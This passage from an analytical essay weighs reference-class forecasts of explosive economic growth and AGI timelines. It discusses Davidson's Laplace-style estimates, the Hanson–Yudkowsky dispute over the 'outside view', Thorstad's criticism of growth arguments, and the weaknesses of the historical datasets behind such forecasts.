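1 − e^(−50λ)

| Class | Past record | Chance within 50 years |
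|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Modis's last three gaps of 46, 46 and 28 years | 71% |
| General-purpose technology | Steam, electricity and computers in about 250 years | 45% |
| Economic transition, per doubling of output | Farming and industry in about 27 doublings | 15% |
| Economic transition, per year | Farming and industry in about 12,000 years | 0.8% |
| Prophecy of a new world | 100 failures and no successes | 1% |

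The third row assumes that output keeps growing at 3% a year, which gives about two more doublings. The last row replaces the formula with Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The number of failures, a hundred, is invented, and with only ten the chance would be 8%. Someone could also dispute the count of zero successes, since a person who predicted in 1800 that machines would remake society was right.

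These numbers are too crude to rely on, but they show where the disagreement comes from. The two rows for economic transitions use the same two events and differ almost twentyfold, only because one measures time in years and the other in growth. The classes also imply different outcomes. Electricity and computers both arrived while income per head in the leading economies grew at a steady rate, so another technology of that kind might leave growth roughly unchanged, whereas a transition like Hanson's would multiply it many times over. The 71% in the first row therefore can't be applied to an economic explosion, which belongs to a different class.

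Davidson did a more careful exercise of this kind in another report for Open Philanthropy in 2021. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and as cheaply. He asked how likely AGI was by 2036, given only how long and how hard people had tried to build it since 1956. With his usual settings, if the chance of success in the first year of research was 1/N, the chance of success between 2020 and 2036, after 64 years of failure, is

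16/(N + 79)

Laplace's rule sets N to 2 and gives 20%. Davidson rejected this because nobody in 1956 should have treated success within a year as a coin toss. He looked for a better N in four reference classes. Ambitious technologies that a serious field was trying to build suggested anything from 50 to 3,000, which gives a chance of 12% to 0.5%. Transformative developments such as farming and industry suggested at least 130. Unsolved mathematical conjectures suggested about 170, since roughly one in 170 gets solved each year. He used the fourth class, technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020, as a check on optimism, because if every such technology had a high chance, the world should expect several revolutions a decade.

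Davidson thought the conjectures had the best data but were the least relevant. He preferred an N of about 300, which gives 4%. Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years raised that to 8%, and counting computing power raised it to 15%. He deliberately left out evidence about how close AI had come, so the figures are now of interest mainly for how much they changed with the unit counted.

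### The dispute over the "outside view"

A forecaster who takes the outside view relies on the record of similar cases and sets aside the details of the one at hand. Taking the inside view means reasoning from those details. Much of the evidence for the outside view comes from everyday tasks. In an experiment described in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

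Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far this lesson applies to AI. Yudkowsky argued that people could find a reference class to fit any outcome after the fact. If one AI rapidly improved itself, they would compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would compare it to the invention of farming, and if nothing happened, to the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel. In *Foom Debate, Again* he complains that farming and industry are Hanson's "one true analogy", while Kurzweil's favourite class is things that follow Moore's law. He suggested listing the past events without their labels and asking how much we can infer from them about the new one. He thought we can infer little about self-improving AI from farming when it is described this way.

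Hanson replied that "intelligence" and "self-improving" are also labels that leave out detail, so people should ask how well others have forecast with them. That is a fair request, but it doesn't settle which reference class to use. He and Yudkowsky couldn't agree on one even for contact with aliens. Hanson thought the obvious guide was past contact between societies. Yudkowsky answered that one could just as well extrapolate from how such contacts have grown more peaceful and predict extremely peaceful aliens.

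Hanson's estimates also varied with the reference class. From his growth modes, he estimated that a new era might begin within a century. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. He also expected it to arrive gradually, because most innovation consists of many small advances. Both forecasts could be right if something other than human-level AI brings the new era, such as the computer emulations of human brains that Hanson has suggested. But progress in AI since then has made his long estimate for it hard to defend.

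Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected to the term "outside view". He had once urged people to use the outside view more, then noticed that they used the term for many different things, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, and feeling that a claim sounded too weird. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. The experiments support only reference classes with real data behind them, and he thought the other methods were getting undeserved credit from those results. He wanted people to drop the term and name their method. A commenter thought it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since most people make clear which one they mean.

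Kokotajlo's advice to name the specific method, rather than call it an "outside view", would clear up a lot here. Roodman's projection is a trend extrapolation, and Hanson's three jumps are closer to an analogy. Asking people when they finished their shopping last year is a good way to predict when they will finish this year, but that success isn't evidence that either of these methods works.

### Thorstad's criticism of growth arguments

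Thorstad criticises philosophers who predict a runaway increase in machine intelligence from past growth. David Chalmers, for example, claims that smarter designers always produce proportionately smarter systems. He cites Alan Turing, whose advantage over an average person let him design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. This is a single point near the start of a curve, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it can't show that the same relation would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. The same objection applies to anyone who infers a long boom from a few fast years.

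He also expects bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process become instantaneous and the rest does not speed up, the whole is only ten times faster. And he doubts that intelligence grows in step with hardware. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains.

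The chess example depends on the units, though. On the usual Elo scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizons are now a candidate, but they grow exponentially partly because METR measures tasks by length. Neither side can use a graph to show how intelligence grows without first defending the scale.

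His opening principle is that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low prior probability, require extraordinary evidence. That probability depends on the reference class. A boom looks far less likely given the recent record of rich countries than given the long record of world output. To show that fast growth ends, he cites the 1960 population forecast and a United Nations projection of about 11 billion people by 2100. He could instead have cited the cost of computing, which kept falling exponentially for more than sixty years. He makes a good case that fast growth today doesn't establish fast growth tomorrow, but a forecast of slow growth also needs an argument.

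### Declining to choose

That is also the best defence of weak reference classes, and Erdil used it in reply to Holtz. Someone who rejects Hanson's jumps and plans for 3% growth is using the last few decades as the reference class. Those decades have far better data but no transitions, so we can't use them to estimate how often transitions happen.

The same point applies to Davidson's formula for AI. Sixty-four years of failure hardly lower the estimate if N was large to begin with. To get a chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%, a forecaster needed to believe before the research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, so sceptics also rely on an assumption about the reference class.

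Erdil's own forecast, in Metaculus' *Phase Transitions and AGI*, also relies on Hanson's data. A commenter on the LessWrong version agreed that the data are a fairly weak reason to expect transformative growth in the next hundred years, and thought their main value was to support the theory that population and technology drive each other's growth. On that view, the forecast should depend more on the theory than on the spacing of past transitions.

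A forecaster can also give equal weight to the two ways of counting economic transitions, which yield 15% and 0.8%, and arrive at about 8%. That average is no better supported than the two estimates behind it, but it should change a lot once someone has evidence about causes. Yudkowsky offers an example of such evidence in *The Weak Inside View*. Human brains ran at the same speed throughout the history of Moore's law, so if designers that think a million times faster took over, progress ought to speed up. He declined to say by how much. A commenter answered that computers already help to design chips, and that each generation needs more of this help just to keep the old pace. Researchers can investigate this disagreement, but they can't run an experiment to settle whether AI is more like farming or the origin of life.

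### Which case has which fault

| Case | A compiler picked the cases | Axes share a variable | Interpolated or inferred data | Too few transitions | Curve chosen after seeing the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone lists | Yes | Yes, in Korotayev's fits | No | No | Yes |
| Huebner's innovations | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Genome size | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| World population | No | Only in Kremer's regression | Yes | No | Yes |
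| World output, Hanson | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| World output, Roodman | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Cost of computing | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of 53 technologies | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| AI task length | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |

Selection is the biggest problem for milestone lists, because the data exist only because someone chose the events. Sharov also chose his five groups, but anyone can count DNA in other groups, as Juckett did. Selection is less of a problem for METR because it chooses its tasks before it knows which ones the next model will solve.

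A shared variable can help or hurt the argument from acceleration. It helped Korotayev get his hyperbola, but it worked against Kremer, who plotted population growth against the population at the start of each period. If a historian's estimate of the population in 1500 is too high, growth after 1500 comes out too low, and the point pairs a large population with slow growth. This kind of error would hide the relation Kremer found. Von Foerster and colleagues avoided the problem by plotting population against the date.

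More data would fix some of these faults but not others. Better archaeology could replace the guesses about ancient populations. Doubling Hanson's 54 points would sharpen his estimate of how fast farming economies grew, but he would still have only two jumps between human eras. Roodman avoids this problem by assuming that growth was one continuous process without separate jumps, so he can use data from every century to estimate it. If that assumption is wrong, his sample of transitions is as small as Hanson's.

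Almost everyone chose a curve after seeing the data. Farmer and Lafond reduced the risk of overfitting by applying one simple rule to every technology and testing it on thousands of forecasts. Later data that match a curve can also ease this concern, as they did for decades with the population formula.

### When flawed datasets agree

Agreement between two datasets supports a claim only if they would be less likely to agree if the claim were false. Suppose two milestone lists would match 90% of the time if history had really accelerated, and 80% of the time if it had not but their compilers shared a habit of spacing events. Someone who considered the two explanations equally likely should, after seeing the lists match, raise the probability of acceleration to only 53%. Ten more lists made with the same habit would add very little evidence.

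Output figures for the years before 1800 are mostly derived from population figures, so citing both as evidence of early acceleration counts the same guesses twice.

The predicted dates cluster between 2026 and 2047 only if one leaves out several others. Von Foerster and colleagues got 2026, Korotayev 2027 and 2029, Kurzweil 2045 and Roodman 2047. But Panov's formula and Hanson's single hyperbola both gave 2004, Roodman's model gave 2175 for population, and Yakovenko's equation gave 3130 when he fitted it to data up to 1700. Kurzweil's date also isn't the end of a hyperbola, and dates from milestone lists fall close to when the lists were compiled, whatever happened in history.

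Datasets support each other better when their faults differ. Mistakes in an atlas of ancient populations can't explain why computing became trillions of times cheaper, and recency bias can't explain why Eurasia was more densely populated than Australia in 1500. A sceptic would have to find a separate error in each dataset to dismiss all of this evidence. But the only finding these sources share is that growth sped up. World population departed from its earlier trend around 1700 and computing in about 1944, which makes it harder to believe that a single process caused both changes.
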